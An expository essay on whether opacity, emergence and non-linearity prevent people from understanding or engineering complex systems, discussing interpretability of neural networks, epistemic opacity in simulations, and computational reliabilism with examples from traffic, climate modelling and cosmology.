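# Whether opacity, emergence and non-linearity prevent complex systems from being understood or built

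## What it means to understand or to build a complex system

A complex system has many parts whose interactions produce organised behaviour without central direction. Ant colonies, economies, living cells and brains are standard examples, and many researchers now include large artificial neural networks. Scientists, philosophers and writers on technology have often held that people cannot understand, or cannot engineer, such systems, and they usually point to three features. Opacity means that a person who studies or uses a process does not know the steps or elements that matter in it. Emergence means that a behaviour belongs to the whole system and to none of its parts. Non-linearity means that effects are not proportional to their causes, or do not simply add up, so a small change can have a large effect.

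The claim has several versions, which deny different things. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), a paper on AI regulation, distinguishes complicated systems, which experts can take apart, analyse and control, from complex ones, where control is "partial, provisional, and often illusory". *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, addresses explanation and argues that researchers probably cannot reduce a large neural network to mechanisms that a person could follow. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) makes a milder claim about prediction, that complex systems are inherently unpredictable and prone to rare but large cascades. Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith go furthest and argue that nobody can build a machine with a human-like mind, because the brain is a complex system.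 Control, explanation, prediction and construction are separate achievements, and an obstacle to one may not prevent the others.

### Which systems count as complex

There is no generally accepted definition of a complex system. In *What is a complex system?*, Ladyman, Lambert and Wiesner (2011) reviewed the features that scientists most often associate with complexity. They found some neither necessary nor sufficient and others too vague to be useful for analysis. They ended with a list of necessary conditions that, they say, may not be sufficient even together. In *Predictability of Complex Systems*, Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) report that there is still no standard definition. They place complex systems between the extremes of a mechanical clock, whose parts interact in simple and predictable ways, and a roll of the dice, whose outcome nobody can predict.

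Besides emergence and non-linearity, Xu and colleagues list self-organisation, adaptability and openness as core characteristics. Self-organisation is order that arises without a controller. Each bird in a flock follows a few local rules (stay close to the neighbours, match their direction, do not collide), and the flock moves together without a leader. Adaptability is the ability of the system or its parts to change behaviour as the surroundings change. Openness is the exchange of matter, energy and information with the outside, which organisms and cities depend on.

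Complex systems are set apart by how their parts affect one another. In *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications*, Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2019) give the example of steam and ice, which consist of the same water molecules and differ only in how the molecules interact. They measure the complexity of a behaviour by the length of its description, which for a system with N possible behaviours is at most log₂ N bits. That is one bit for a light bulb that is either on or off, and two bits for a device with four settings. The length also depends on the scale of the description. At the scale of single molecules, a gas needs a longer description than a human being made of the same molecules, because the gas molecules can be anywhere. At the scale of everyday perception, a temperature and a pressure describe the gas almost completely, while the human still needs a long account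 of limbs, gestures and speech. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam treat a gradual increase in detail from large scales to small ones as a defining feature of complex systems.

Some authors include the difficulty in their definition of a complex system. Xu and colleagues remark that complex systems are inherently unpredictable, since otherwise nobody would call them complex. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* treats complex systems as different in kind from complicated ones, and lists among their features behaviours that nobody can infer from the elements in isolation. Such definitions make part of the disputed claim true before anyone has examined a case. The isolation test also fails to separate complex systems from merely complicated ones such as clocks, because nobody can infer a clock's time-keeping from its separate gears without knowing how they mesh. A system that people designed can still be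 complex. Engineers planned every substation in a power grid, yet Xu and colleagues treat grids as complex systems. They credit complexity research with shifting grid design from backing up single components to making the whole network resilient, a change they say has made large blackouts much rarer. The definition by many interacting parts, organised behaviour and no central direction has the advantage of leaving open what people can know about such a system or do with it.

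### Kinds of understanding

In ordinary speech, a person who understands something can explain it, predict what it will do and handle it. With a complex system, a person may be able to do one of these without the others. Traffic jams illustrate the difference. Traffic on a busy road sometimes stops with no visible cause, such as an accident or roadworks, and the jam clears after a while.

A mechanistic explanation accounts for a behaviour by the parts, what they do and how they are organised. The mechanistic explanation of the jam is that one driver brakes slightly, the driver behind reacts a moment late and has to brake harder, the next brakes harder still, and a wave of stopping cars travels backwards along the road. Lord Kelvin held that understanding a subject in physics meant being able to make a mechanical model of it. Physicists had to give up that standard as a general rule when quantum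 theory arrived, but biologists, and now AI researchers, still pursue a looser version of it. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that methods which explain an AI system piece by piece fail to show how it works as a whole. They want researchers to uncover its functional organisation with the coordinated strategies that life scientists use on organisms.

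Predicting a system's behavior is a different skill from explaining it. Someone who can explain the jam still cannot predict when, or behind which car, the next one will start. Conversely, Babylonian astronomers forecast eclipses from recorded cycles without a correct account of what moves the Moon. Xu and colleagues consider prediction harder than explanation and better evidence for a theory, because a clever theorist can nearly always fit an explanation to a past event. They cite a saying among economists that no theory can predict a crisis, while theories that explain one are everywhere. In many complex systems, researchers can predict the statistics of how the system responds to disturbances, but not how large its response to a particular disturbance will be. Seismologists, for example, know roughly how often earthquakes of a given size strike a region, but cannot predict the day one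 will strike.

Pragmatic understanding is the ability to anticipate the character of a system's behaviour without exact calculation, and to intervene successfully. The idea of anticipating behaviour in this way goes back to the philosopher Henk de Regt. According to a review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he calls a theory intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic qualitative consequences without performing exact calculations. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as a swarm of molecules can see that heating it in a closed vessel will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. The idea of successful intervention comes from the philosopher of science Johannes Lenhard. His *Surprised by a Nanowire* (2005) examines nanoscale simulations of matter, where both the material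 and the simulation behave in surprising ways. Researchers run a calculation, vary it, and view the results as pictures. In time they get a feeling for how the model behaves and can control the phenomenon, even though they cannot follow the model's inner steps. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, combine the two ideas and apply them to engineers who train neural networks.

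On de Regt's view, pragmatic understanding depends on scientists' skills and context, so a theory that one generation finds unintelligible may become intelligible to the next. Stuart's *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* makes skill central. Skills, unlike mere abilities, are specific to a task, learnable, and partly under the control of the person who has them. In the pragmatic sense, then, the claim that nobody understands a system applies only to a particular group of people at a particular time.

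Another philosophical account ties understanding to unification. Michael Friedman proposed in 1974 that science gives understanding by reducing the number of independent facts we must accept without explanation. Philip Kitcher developed the idea in 1981, arguing that science unifies by using a few patterns of argument repeatedly to derive many conclusions. Xu and colleagues classify the phantom jam as a case of self-organised criticality, which physicists first studied in a model of a sandpile, where one added grain may move nothing or start an avalanche. If the classification is right, someone who understands the sandpile already understands something about traffic. This kind of unification matters for complex systems because it can connect systems whose parts have little in common, such as cars and grains of sand, without a full account of those parts.

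### Kinds of engineering

"Engineering" covers at least five activities, which require different knowledge. Building means making a new system that performs a wanted function. Copying means producing another instance of an existing system, or reproducing its behaviour. A gardener who takes a cutting copies a plant, and anyone with the file that defines a neural network can copy it exactly; neither needs to know how the original works. Repairing means restoring a lost function, often with knowledge of only the damaged part. Bone-setters treated fractures long before physiologists could explain how bone heals.

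Controlling means steering an existing system towards a chosen state or away from a bad one. Road traffic again provides an example, Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down. In a standard textbook version, 4,000 drivers travel from one town to another by two routes. One route begins with a narrow stretch and ends with a wide one, and the other reverses the order. A wide stretch always takes 45 minutes, while a narrow one takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it. The drivers split evenly, and everyone arrives after 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then the authorities open a link between the midpoints that takes almost no time to drive, so that a driver can take both narrow stretches. Every driver does this, because a narrow stretch takes at most 40 minutes and a wide one always takes 45. Everyone now needs 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can gain by going back to an old route alone,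 since that would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes. The slowdown arises from the traffic as a whole and nobody intends it, but simple arithmetic is enough to explain it and find a remedy. As Xu and colleagues note, planners who understand the mechanism can identify the roads responsible and close them under specific conditions.

Assurance is justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably in the conditions of its use. An engineer can build a working system without achieving assurance, because a system that performs well in every trial its makers have run may still fail in a situation they did not think of. AI Frontiers observes that risks often arise in such unusual cases.

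### Where understanding and building come apart

Familiar cases show that one can understand a thing without being able to build it, or build it without understanding it. The physicist Richard Feynman wrote that what he could not create, he did not understand, which taken literally makes being able to build a thing a condition of understanding it. Many people hold the converse, that one has to understand a thing before one can build it, and there is some truth in both claims.

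Understanding and building go together in the case of a microprocessor, which its designers understand and its manufacturers build. A modern chip has billions of transistors, and no single engineer knows what each one does. The designers manage because they work in layers. A few transistors form a logic gate, gates form an adder, and adders and memory cells form a processor. A person working at one layer can mostly ignore the details of the layer beneath. The team as a whole understands the chip, with the help of documents and software.

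Meteorologists largely understand how hurricanes work. Warm seawater evaporates, and the vapour condenses in the rising air and releases heat. The pressure at the surface falls, more moist air flows in, and the Earth's rotation bends the inflow into a spiral. Nobody has built a hurricane, mainly because it would take far more heat and water than anyone could assemble.

The steam engine is the opposite case. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712. Sadi Carnot published his analysis of the work that heat can do in 1824, and physicists stated the laws of thermodynamics around the middle of the century. For more than a hundred years, engineers built, sold and improved engines without the theory that explains what limits them. But Newcomen knew that steam leaves a partial vacuum when it condenses and that the atmosphere then drives the piston down. He had a rough account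 of the mechanism and a good deal of pragmatic understanding, but without the general theory he could not calculate how much better an engine could become.

No one has yet fully understood the human brain or built one. Neuroscientists disagree about why understanding has come slowly. Aeon's *How the human brain is like a murmuration of starlings* describes the brain as a complex system with collective properties that studying its parts in isolation cannot fully explain, but acknowledges that this framework is still a minority view in the field.

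Neural networks belong with the steam engine, and they need a fuller description because they are the most disputed case. An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small, similar operations called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a factor called a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function that acts roughly as a threshold. The outputs of one layer of neurons are the inputs of the next, and the last layer gives the answer, for instance the name of the animal in a picture. Engineers choose the arrangement of the neurons but not the final weights, which start as random numbers and change during training. In the usual procedure, which Stein and Raidl set out, an algorithm runs the network on an example with a known right answer, and a formula called the loss function measures how far the network's output is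 from that answer. The algorithm then calculates, for every weight, the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: new weight = old weight − ε × slope, where ε, the learning rate, controls the size of the step. With a weight of 0.50, a slope of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 0.48. After many such steps the loss is low, and researchers test the network on examples that were not in the training data.

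That description uses only elementary arithmetic and calculus, and the people who train a network can inspect every number in it, but they cannot readily say why a large trained network gives the answers it does. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, a paper on the large language models behind today's chatbots, Havlík (2025) speaks of "creation without understanding", but adds that the phrase exaggerates, since engineers set out to make such networks and know exactly what a single neuron does. Like Newcomen, the engineers have some kinds of understanding and lack others. They know the rule by which the network forms and have much practical experience with it, but they mostly lack a mechanistic explanation of what the finished weights do together.

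### The general argument

The various claims that complexity defeats understanding or engineering share a form:

1. The system has feature F (opacity, emergence or non-linearity).
2. Because of F, people cannot obtain some knowledge K about the system.
3. People need K in order to understand the system, or to engineer it.
4. Therefore people cannot understand the system, or cannot engineer it.

The conclusion follows from the premises only if "K", "understand" and "engineer" mean the same thing throughout, and often they don't. An author may show that nobody can predict the exact state of a system a month ahead, then conclude that nobody can understand it. But the third premise is false when "K" is that kind of prediction and "understand" means having a mechanistic explanation.

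The argument can fail even when its second premise is true, as it does for a gas. Let F be the number of molecules and K the position and speed of each. Nobody can obtain K. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam say that a full description of all the small-scale details is out of reach even for relatively simple systems, so a sound analysis has to describe only those properties that do not depend on all the details. For a gas, these properties include pressure and temperature, which engineers use to design refrigerators and turbines. The success with gases does not establish whether a cell, a brain or a neural network has equally useful large-scale properties, which is an empirical question.

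There is also a serious case for the third premise. Xu and colleagues hold that a theory that cannot predict the future with reasonable accuracy will probably fail as a basis for intervention. If so, anything that prevents prediction may also prevent control. But engineers need to predict only the quantity they want to change. A planner who closes a road to undo Braess's paradox, for example, must forecast average travel times but not any one driver's route.

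Two of the works on neural networks disagree about these premises. AI Frontiers accepts the second, taking K to be a step-by-step account of the network's mechanism, but rejects the third for safety, because researchers can work with and adjust patterns of activity across many neurons without knowing the underlying mechanism. Kästner and Crook accept the third, because they think safety requires a functional understanding of the whole system, but reject the second, because they expect the methods of the life sciences to provide that understanding. Both works accept that the networks are complex, but this does not settle whether anyone can make them safe.

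### Three strengths of "prevent"

"Cannot" in the second premise may mean three things. It may mean that the knowledge is impossible in principle, so no knower could obtain it, whatever time, memory and instruments were available. Strong emergence, the supposed case of a behaviour that does not follow even in principle from the parts and their laws, would make a derivation from the parts impossible in this sense. "Cannot" may also mean that the knowledge exceeds what a human mind can take in, though a different kind of knower might manage. Or it may mean only that people have not spent the labour, money or computing time needed to obtain the knowledge, and may not want to.

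The conclusion can be no stronger than the premises. If K takes a lot of resources, then so does understanding or engineering, and the amount needed may fall. Writers on complexity often move between claims about principle, human limits and resources without saying so. AI Frontiers attributes the failure of mechanistic research on neural networks to "a flawed foundational assumption", which sounds like an objection of principle. Part of its argument concerns human limits. The weights of an advanced model fill a file measured in terabytes, and nobody should expect to compress it into a paragraph that a person can hold in short-term memory. Much of its evidence, however, concerns the resources the research takes and the results it produces. Researchers at DeepMind, for example, worked for months on a model with 70 billion weights to find a group of neurons involved in a single task, and their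 account held up less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Such evidence can support the article's recommendation to spend less on this research, but not the claim that no explanation exists.

The limits of the human mind also restrict people less than they seem to, because people rarely work without aids. No engineer could hold the layout of a modern chip in memory, and if understanding required that, nobody would understand one. Design teams split the layout into blocks, write down what each block must do, and use software to check that billions of connections match the plan. Whether people can understand a system that nobody designed in a similar way depends on whether it has such blocks and whether an investigator can find them without a plan.

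## Opacity: what cannot be followed and what can still be understood

The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys introduced the idea of opacity into the study of computing. Writing in 2004 about computer simulations, which calculate step by step how a system such as the atmosphere would develop, he remarked that nobody can inspect most of the steps between the starting state and the final one. In 2009 he gave a general definition, which *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) examines at length. A process is epistemically opaque to a knower X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly those that matter for knowledge of the process. It is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

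Both definitions are relative to a knower. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, calls ordinary opacity "weak" because it depends on what a person knows at the time and can disappear as she learns. A refrigerator, for example, is opaque to most of its owners but transparent to a good repairer. Essential opacity persists however much a person learns, but it also depends on the knower. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, traces it to limits on the amount and kind of information that a given sort of knower can process, and notes that Humphreys allowed for a computer-based science that AI systems but not humans could follow. Essential opacity is therefore a claim about human limits and does not imply that no knower could follow the process.

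In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2026) counts a process as opaque when the person responsible for a decision cannot survey its steps in time. By this definition, government departments are opaque too, since no head of government can watch every official. A reader objected that an auditor can later find out what officials did, but nobody can do the same for a language model. Schliesser liked the distinction but did not rule out better auditing of models in future.

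### Sources, levels and degrees

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) lists as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is opaque because it is proprietary. Its owner could end that opacity by publishing the program, and teaching can reduce technical illiteracy, so an argument that complexity prevents understanding has to rest on the third source alone. Burrell described that source as a mismatch between how machine-learning programs optimise over many variables and how people reason. A spam filter may weigh thousands of words at once, whereas a person explaining why a message is spam mentions two or three.

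Skilled programmers also find their own systems opaque, and Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, separates three things that they may fail to know:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the rules by which the whole program turns an input into an output. Climate modellers lose some of it when they add "kludges", local fixes that make the program work but have no basis in theory.
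- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey once ran the same model in two standard software packages and, by comparing the results, found coding errors that their field had overlooked.
- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in one run, on particular hardware and with particular data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope and corrupt its data even when the algorithm and the code have no faults.

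A person can understand a system at any one level without understanding it at the others. An engineer can trace every number through a small neural network and see how the code produces the answer without knowing what general rule the trained network follows. People who disagree about whether the network is opaque may therefore both be right, because they may be talking about different levels.

The philosopher Florian Boge drew another distinction for neural networks in 2022, which Doboszewski and Elder describe as the difference between opacity about how a network learns and opacity about what it learns. Greif uses "how" more broadly, to include how the finished model operates. Someone may know how a network learns or operates without knowing what it has learned. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, mentions networks that sort medical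 images into cancer and non-cancer by using non-medical information in the image. The engineers may know the training procedure and still not know that the network has learned this shortcut.

Humphreys became more pessimistic in his later work. According to Ratti, he held that a neural network makes its own representations of the data, and that scientists often cannot translate these into the terms of their discipline. People might then lose their central place in science. Ratti thinks that Humphreys neglected the parts of the work that scientists still control, such as design choices. In one of his examples, a psychiatrist chooses the quantities that a program extracts from brain scans, such as the thickness of the cortex. Other psychiatrists can follow and criticise this choice, but they mostly cannot do so if the network constructs its own quantities.

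Opacity can also be a matter of degree. San Pedro argues that a process becomes less opaque to a person as she learns more about it, and that two processes may be opaque to her to different degrees. He extends this to essential opacity, where a knower's nature limits how much she can learn about a process. Humans may therefore still be able to learn a lot about a process that is essentially opaque to them.

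All these accounts explain opacity at least partly by what the knower lacks. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, holds that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from the knower's limits and would not change if those limits did. A possible example from the telescope is a cosmic ray that flips a bit without any instrument recording it. Nobody, however intelligent, could reconstruct the event from the final number alone. This kind of opacity would be stronger than Humphreys' essential opacity, because it would affect every knower who has the same evidence. But the remedy here is ordinary, since telescope builders fit circuits that detect and repair flipped bits.

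### Checking every step

The reason people most often give for opacity is the number of steps. A language model that uses all of its 100 billion weights performs roughly one multiplication per weight each time it produces a word or piece of a word. A person who checked one multiplication a second without rest would need about 3,170 years to check those 100 billion multiplications.

The number of multiplications doesn't prove that nobody can understand the model, because checking the arithmetic and understanding the model are different tasks. Suppose the computer stores all its intermediate results and a million people each check 100,000 multiplications, at one per second. After about 28 hours they would know that the arithmetic is right, but even if they pooled their notes, they would not know why the model produced that word and not another.

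Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, whose 2018 account Beisbart discusses, equate opacity with the impossibility of checking by hand. They took the idea from a debate about mathematics. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match, but they needed a computer to check more than 1,000 configurations. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that such a proof is "unsurveyable", because no mathematician can go through it by hand in a reasonable time.

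Beisbart agrees that people cannot check most simulations by hand but argues that their opacity involves more than this. Programmers have long known the problem and deal with it by running a program on cases whose answers they already know. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every computation in a simulation but still lacks understanding. She knows that a variable was above 0.8 at one step and above 1 at the next, but she may not know that the earlier value was the reason for the later one. She also may not know what would have happened if one of the computations had gone wrong. Creel similarly concludes that a person who lived long enough to trace a large program line by line might still not grasp how the steps work together or how much each one contributed to the result.

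Beisbart therefore goes back to the everyday sense of "opacity". He calls a method opaque to the extent that it is difficult for average scientists who have set it up and applied it for the first time to know and understand why its outcomes arise. His main example is the British Met Office's climate model HadCM3, which gave a rise in average sea level of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Scientists can know, in a thin sense, why the model gave this figure. It follows from the initial state and the model's equations, and tests indicate that the program solves the equations well enough. To understand why, they would also have to be able to say how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently, or what change in the model would have brought it down to 0.32 metres.

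A scientist can alter the clouds in the model and run the program again. Beisbart thinks the need to do so confirms the opacity, because an inference that takes a lot of computing is difficult. He cites a measurement from 2011 in which one processor needed about four hours to simulate a month with a low-resolution version of HadCM3. At that rate, simulating the 110 years up to 2100 would take 220 days. This part of the difficulty is a matter of resources, since faster hardware shortens the wait. Lenhard observed that scientists also learn from repeated runs and come to anticipate what the model will do. Beisbart grants this, but he thinks they learn mostly qualitative lessons, such as that rainfall goes up when a certain parameter does, whereas climate scientists often want numbers. The scientists therefore do come to understand the model in the pragmatic sense, though not as well as they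 would like.

### The argument from opacity

With Humphreys' definition, the argument that opacity prevents understanding or engineering runs as follows:

1. A complex process has more elements than any person can know.
2. Therefore nobody can know all of its epistemically relevant elements.
3. To understand or engineer the process, a person must know all of its epistemically relevant elements.
4. Therefore nobody can understand or engineer it.

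Whether a process has too many elements depends on how one divides it. A climate simulation that covers 400 years in half-hour steps has about seven million time steps, each with a vast amount of arithmetic. The same simulation, described as coarsely as possible, is one computation that takes an initial state and gives an approximate solution to some equations. Beisbart sees a dilemma for Humphreys. Large elements are plainly relevant, but there are few of them and scientists can know their results. If the elements are as small as single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that all of them are relevant, so the step from "too many elements" to "too many relevant elements" needs a further reason.

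Beisbart objects that if each investigator could decide what is relevant, a process would stop being opaque to anyone who did not care about its workings. The objection is much weaker once the question is fixed. Suppose a scientist wants to know why the model gives 0.44 metres and not 0.32. An element is then relevant if changing it would have changed the answer by about that difference, regardless of what she cares about. Changing the last digit in one addition may make no noticeable difference to a long-term average, while treating clouds differently may make a large one.

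San Pedro shows with a pendulum how far a good choice of level can reduce opacity. Let θ be the pendulum's angle from the vertical, L its length and g the acceleration due to gravity. Its motion obeys

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0.

This equation has no simple general solution, and a computer usually approximates one in many small steps. For small swings, however, sin θ is almost equal to θ. At 10 degrees the two differ by about half a per cent. Putting θ in place of sin θ gives an equation that anyone with some calculus can solve:

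θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t),

where θ₀ is the angle at which the pendulum starts from rest. One swing back and forth takes 2π√(L/g), or about two seconds for a pendulum one metre long. A person who knows the formula can say at once that a pendulum four times as long will take twice the time. That is the kind of "what if" question that Susan could not answer, and the person with the formula has not followed a single step of the simulation. The formula has limits, which are also known. If the pendulum starts at 90 degrees, the true time is about 18 per cent longer than the formula gives.

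The pendulum is an easy example because it is not a complex system. San Pedro accepts that with complex systems, experts usually cannot remove opacity completely. He also considers the worry that an expert's simplification only moves the opacity from the program into the expert's judgement. That doesn't happen with the pendulum, because anyone can calculate the size of the neglected part of sin θ. A climate modeller's kludge is more suspect because it may come with no such calculation. In some systems, small details also matter. Ratti notes that altering a few pixels, too slightly for a person to notice, can make an image-recognition network much less accurate. Researchers have to find out case by case which details they can ignore, and opacity may slow them down.

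The remaining premise is that understanding or engineering a system requires knowing all the relevant elements. If "relevant" means "capable of changing the answer", the premise is more plausible for understanding than for engineering, but it is still too strong. Understanding comes in degrees, and a person who knows the most important factors understands something. Scientists routinely work with such partial knowledge. Greif points out that they design models to be partial and accept opacity in elements they judge irrelevant to the phenomenon.

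Opacity does not prevent people from building a system, but it threatens their ability to repair it and their confidence in its safety. The people who wrote HadCM3 built a working system that is opaque to them, as do the engineers who train neural networks. Beisbart remarks that a scientist who understands why a simulation produced a certain outcome can find a bug more easily. Schliesser compares language models with aircraft, which carry recorders so that investigators can reconstruct a crash. He fears that after a failure involving a language model, investigators may not be able to establish which instruction or internal state was responsible. One of his readers replied that newer models write out a chain of reasoning, which often shows what went wrong but is not guaranteed to.

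If "opaque" means "difficult to understand", as Beisbart defines it, then an opaque system is difficult to understand by definition, and the argument doesn't need the premises above. But an author who uses the word this way has to show that the system is difficult to understand before calling it opaque, and counting its steps is not enough. Some authors count steps to establish opacity in Humphreys' sense, then draw conclusions that follow only from opacity in Beisbart's.

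### Learning about the world from an opaque model

Scientists often care less about a model than about what it represents, and they may learn about the world from a model whose workings they do not understand. Many philosophers doubt that such a model gives them more than predictions. Creel argues that a person who sees only the inputs and outputs of a closed system cannot explain it mechanistically. Some physicists had the same worry about the Large Hadron Collider. Its detectors register about 600 million particle collisions a second, and its computers keep about 100 of them. Other physicists were considering using neural networks to choose which collisions to keep, and nobody would have been able to say why a network kept one and discarded another.

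In a 2022 paper that Doboszewski and Elder discuss, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues instead that understanding is limited by "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model with the phenomenon, and not by complexity or opacity in themselves. If independent research has already established that certain features of an image indicate an asteroid, astronomers can learn about asteroids from a network that finds those features, even if they cannot follow how it works. Without evidence that the features a network uses are related to the phenomenon, they can learn very little from its success about why the phenomenon occurs.

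Creel describes a political model that the economist Ray Fair proposed in 1978. It holds that a strong economy outweighs other influences on an election, so the party in power wins when the economy is doing well. The correlation holds up fairly well, but critics replied that it would not be a satisfactory theory until someone explained the processes behind it. Creel calls the model opaque for this reason. Yet the rule is short and anyone can apply it by hand, so it is hardly opaque in Humphreys' sense. Its users lack knowledge of how the economy affects voters. A model that is easy to follow can therefore fail to give understanding for the reason Sullivan identifies.

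It is harder to show whether an opaque model can succeed, and the best evidence comes from cosmology. Cosmologists study how galaxies gather into clusters and filaments with N-body simulations, which calculate how large numbers of bodies move under their mutual gravity, and they use machine-learning models alongside them. Helen Meskhidze argued in 2023 that the learned models give scientific understanding, partly because the simulations already contain the physics that matters for the growth of large structures. Doboszewski and Elder agree that one has to judge the whole method, not just the network. Meskhidze's case shows that adding an opaque component need not spoil an explanation. It gives less support to the idea that a network could explain something by itself, since the understanding rests on simulations whose physics is known.

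Another result from cosmology shows why opacity still matters. In 2022, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues trained networks on about 2,000 simulated universes with roughly a million galaxies. From a single galaxy, a network could estimate the density of matter in its universe to within about 10 per cent. But networks trained on one family of simulations, IllustrisTNG, failed on galaxies from another, SIMBA, and vice versa. Doboszewski and Elder suggest that differences between the simulations may explain the failure, but say that the networks' opacity makes this hard to establish. Sullivan would say that the networks' link to the real universe is uncertain. This uncertainty is a separate obstacle from opacity, but the cosmologists would find it easier to reduce if they knew what the networks had learned.

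The two are also hard to separate in research on black holes. The Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide array of radio telescopes, has produced images of two black holes, M87* in the galaxy M87 and Sagittarius A* at the centre of our own. To work out the physical conditions around them, astrophysicists simulate hot, magnetised gas in strong gravity. For Sagittarius A*, they compared their simulations with eleven facts from observation. None of the standard models matched all eleven, although two matched the nine that do not concern how the source varies over time. Six less conventional models matched all eleven at first, but each failed on at least one in longer runs. The astrophysicists could not tell whether the physics was incomplete, one of the measurements was wrong, or the numerical methods were at fault.

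Doboszewski and Elder regard these simulations as opaque because scientists cannot determine which features account for their successes and failures. One could object that this problem usually arises when scientists test several assumptions at once, and that a theory worked out on paper can fail for reasons just as hard to identify. They acknowledge that the astrophysicists are testing the simulations and the properties of the black hole at the same time. They answer that with a fully transparent model, the astrophysicists could trace how each assumption affects the result and so narrow down which ones might be wrong. For M87*, simulations of the same type include a clear group that reproduces the observations, although nobody could check those by hand either. The number of steps alone therefore cannot explain the trouble with Sagittarius A*.

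The images do not depend on these simulations. Several imaging methods with different assumptions mostly produced a ring for Sagittarius A*. The astronomers trust the ring because the methods agree, but they do not trust the bright spots on it, whose positions change with the method. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that scientists need to understand how the simulations of the gas work, but that they could use some machine-learning tools without this understanding if they have other ways to check the results. This is close to computational reliabilism, the view that people may trust a program because it reliably gives correct results, even if they do not know how it works.

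## Relying on a system that is tested but not understood

Computational reliabilism is the view that, with some qualifications, assurance doesn't require understanding. Durán and Formanek (2018) developed it for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust*. They accept that nobody can check every step of a large simulation but deny that anyone has to. They start from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a reliable espresso machine, which will probably make another good cup tomorrow, unlike an unreliable machine that made one good cup by luck.

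On Goldman's theory, a person need not know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek ask for more. A scientist who trusts a simulation must be able to give reasons for thinking it reliable, and they list four sources of such reasons:

- Verification and validation: programmers verify that the program solves the model's equations correctly, and scientists validate its results against measurements.
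- Robustness analysis: scientists model the same thing in several different ways and see which results the models share.
- A history of success and failure: programmers know which techniques have worked before and which have not.
- Expert knowledge: specialists choose the assumptions and judge whether a result falls within a plausible range. Durán and Formanek consider this source weak on its own, though climate scientists have to lean on it because they have few data for validation.

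Their example of robustness analysis is a pair of simulations of an influenza-like epidemic in Italy. The first represented individuals and their contacts, and the second represented whole populations linked by travel. The predicted peak times were very close, but in the second simulation the epidemic reached 5 to 10 per cent more of the population. The researchers traced the difference to the second model's assumption that people mix evenly. They needed to understand epidemics to find this, but they did not need to follow the arithmetic.

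In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the view to machine learning and argues that a good score is not enough to justify believing a system's output. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It scored 0.95, where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect system 1. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained it, it did no better than chance, so the first result was not just due to memorising the photographs. Durán still argues that no one should believe the network's classifications, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted theory connects these with facial features such as the distance between the eyes. He reaches this conclusion from knowledge of crime, without looking inside the network. Under computational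 reliabilism, then, people can rely on an algorithm without understanding how it works, but they still need to understand the subject it is applied to.

### Conditions that the tests left out

A system's record of success is evidence only of how it will perform under similar conditions. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, describes a hospital that trains a network to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The positive images come from one public collection and the negative images from another, which shows a different amount of space above the patient's shoulders. The network learns to use that space to tell positive images from negative ones. It does very well on test images from the same two collections and worse on images from elsewhere.

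Defenders of reliabilism can reply that the hospital measured reliability in the wrong place, and that if the network were accurate in the wards, it would not matter which part of the image it used. Vandenburgh disagrees, and compares the network to a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. A person who reads the clock has a true belief, but could easily have had a false one. Similarly, the network's answer might have been different if the patient had stood a little lower. He concludes that people should trust an algorithm only if they are in a position to know that its answers are correct, and that a high success rate does not put them in that position.

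The two sides disagree about the definition of knowledge, but they are closer in practice, because a hospital rarely has a record of how a system performs in all the conditions it will meet. Durán and Formanek themselves warn that a method with a long history of success in one field may be unreliable in another. Durán's example of what he calls a locally reliable system is Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments. It reportedly did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors.

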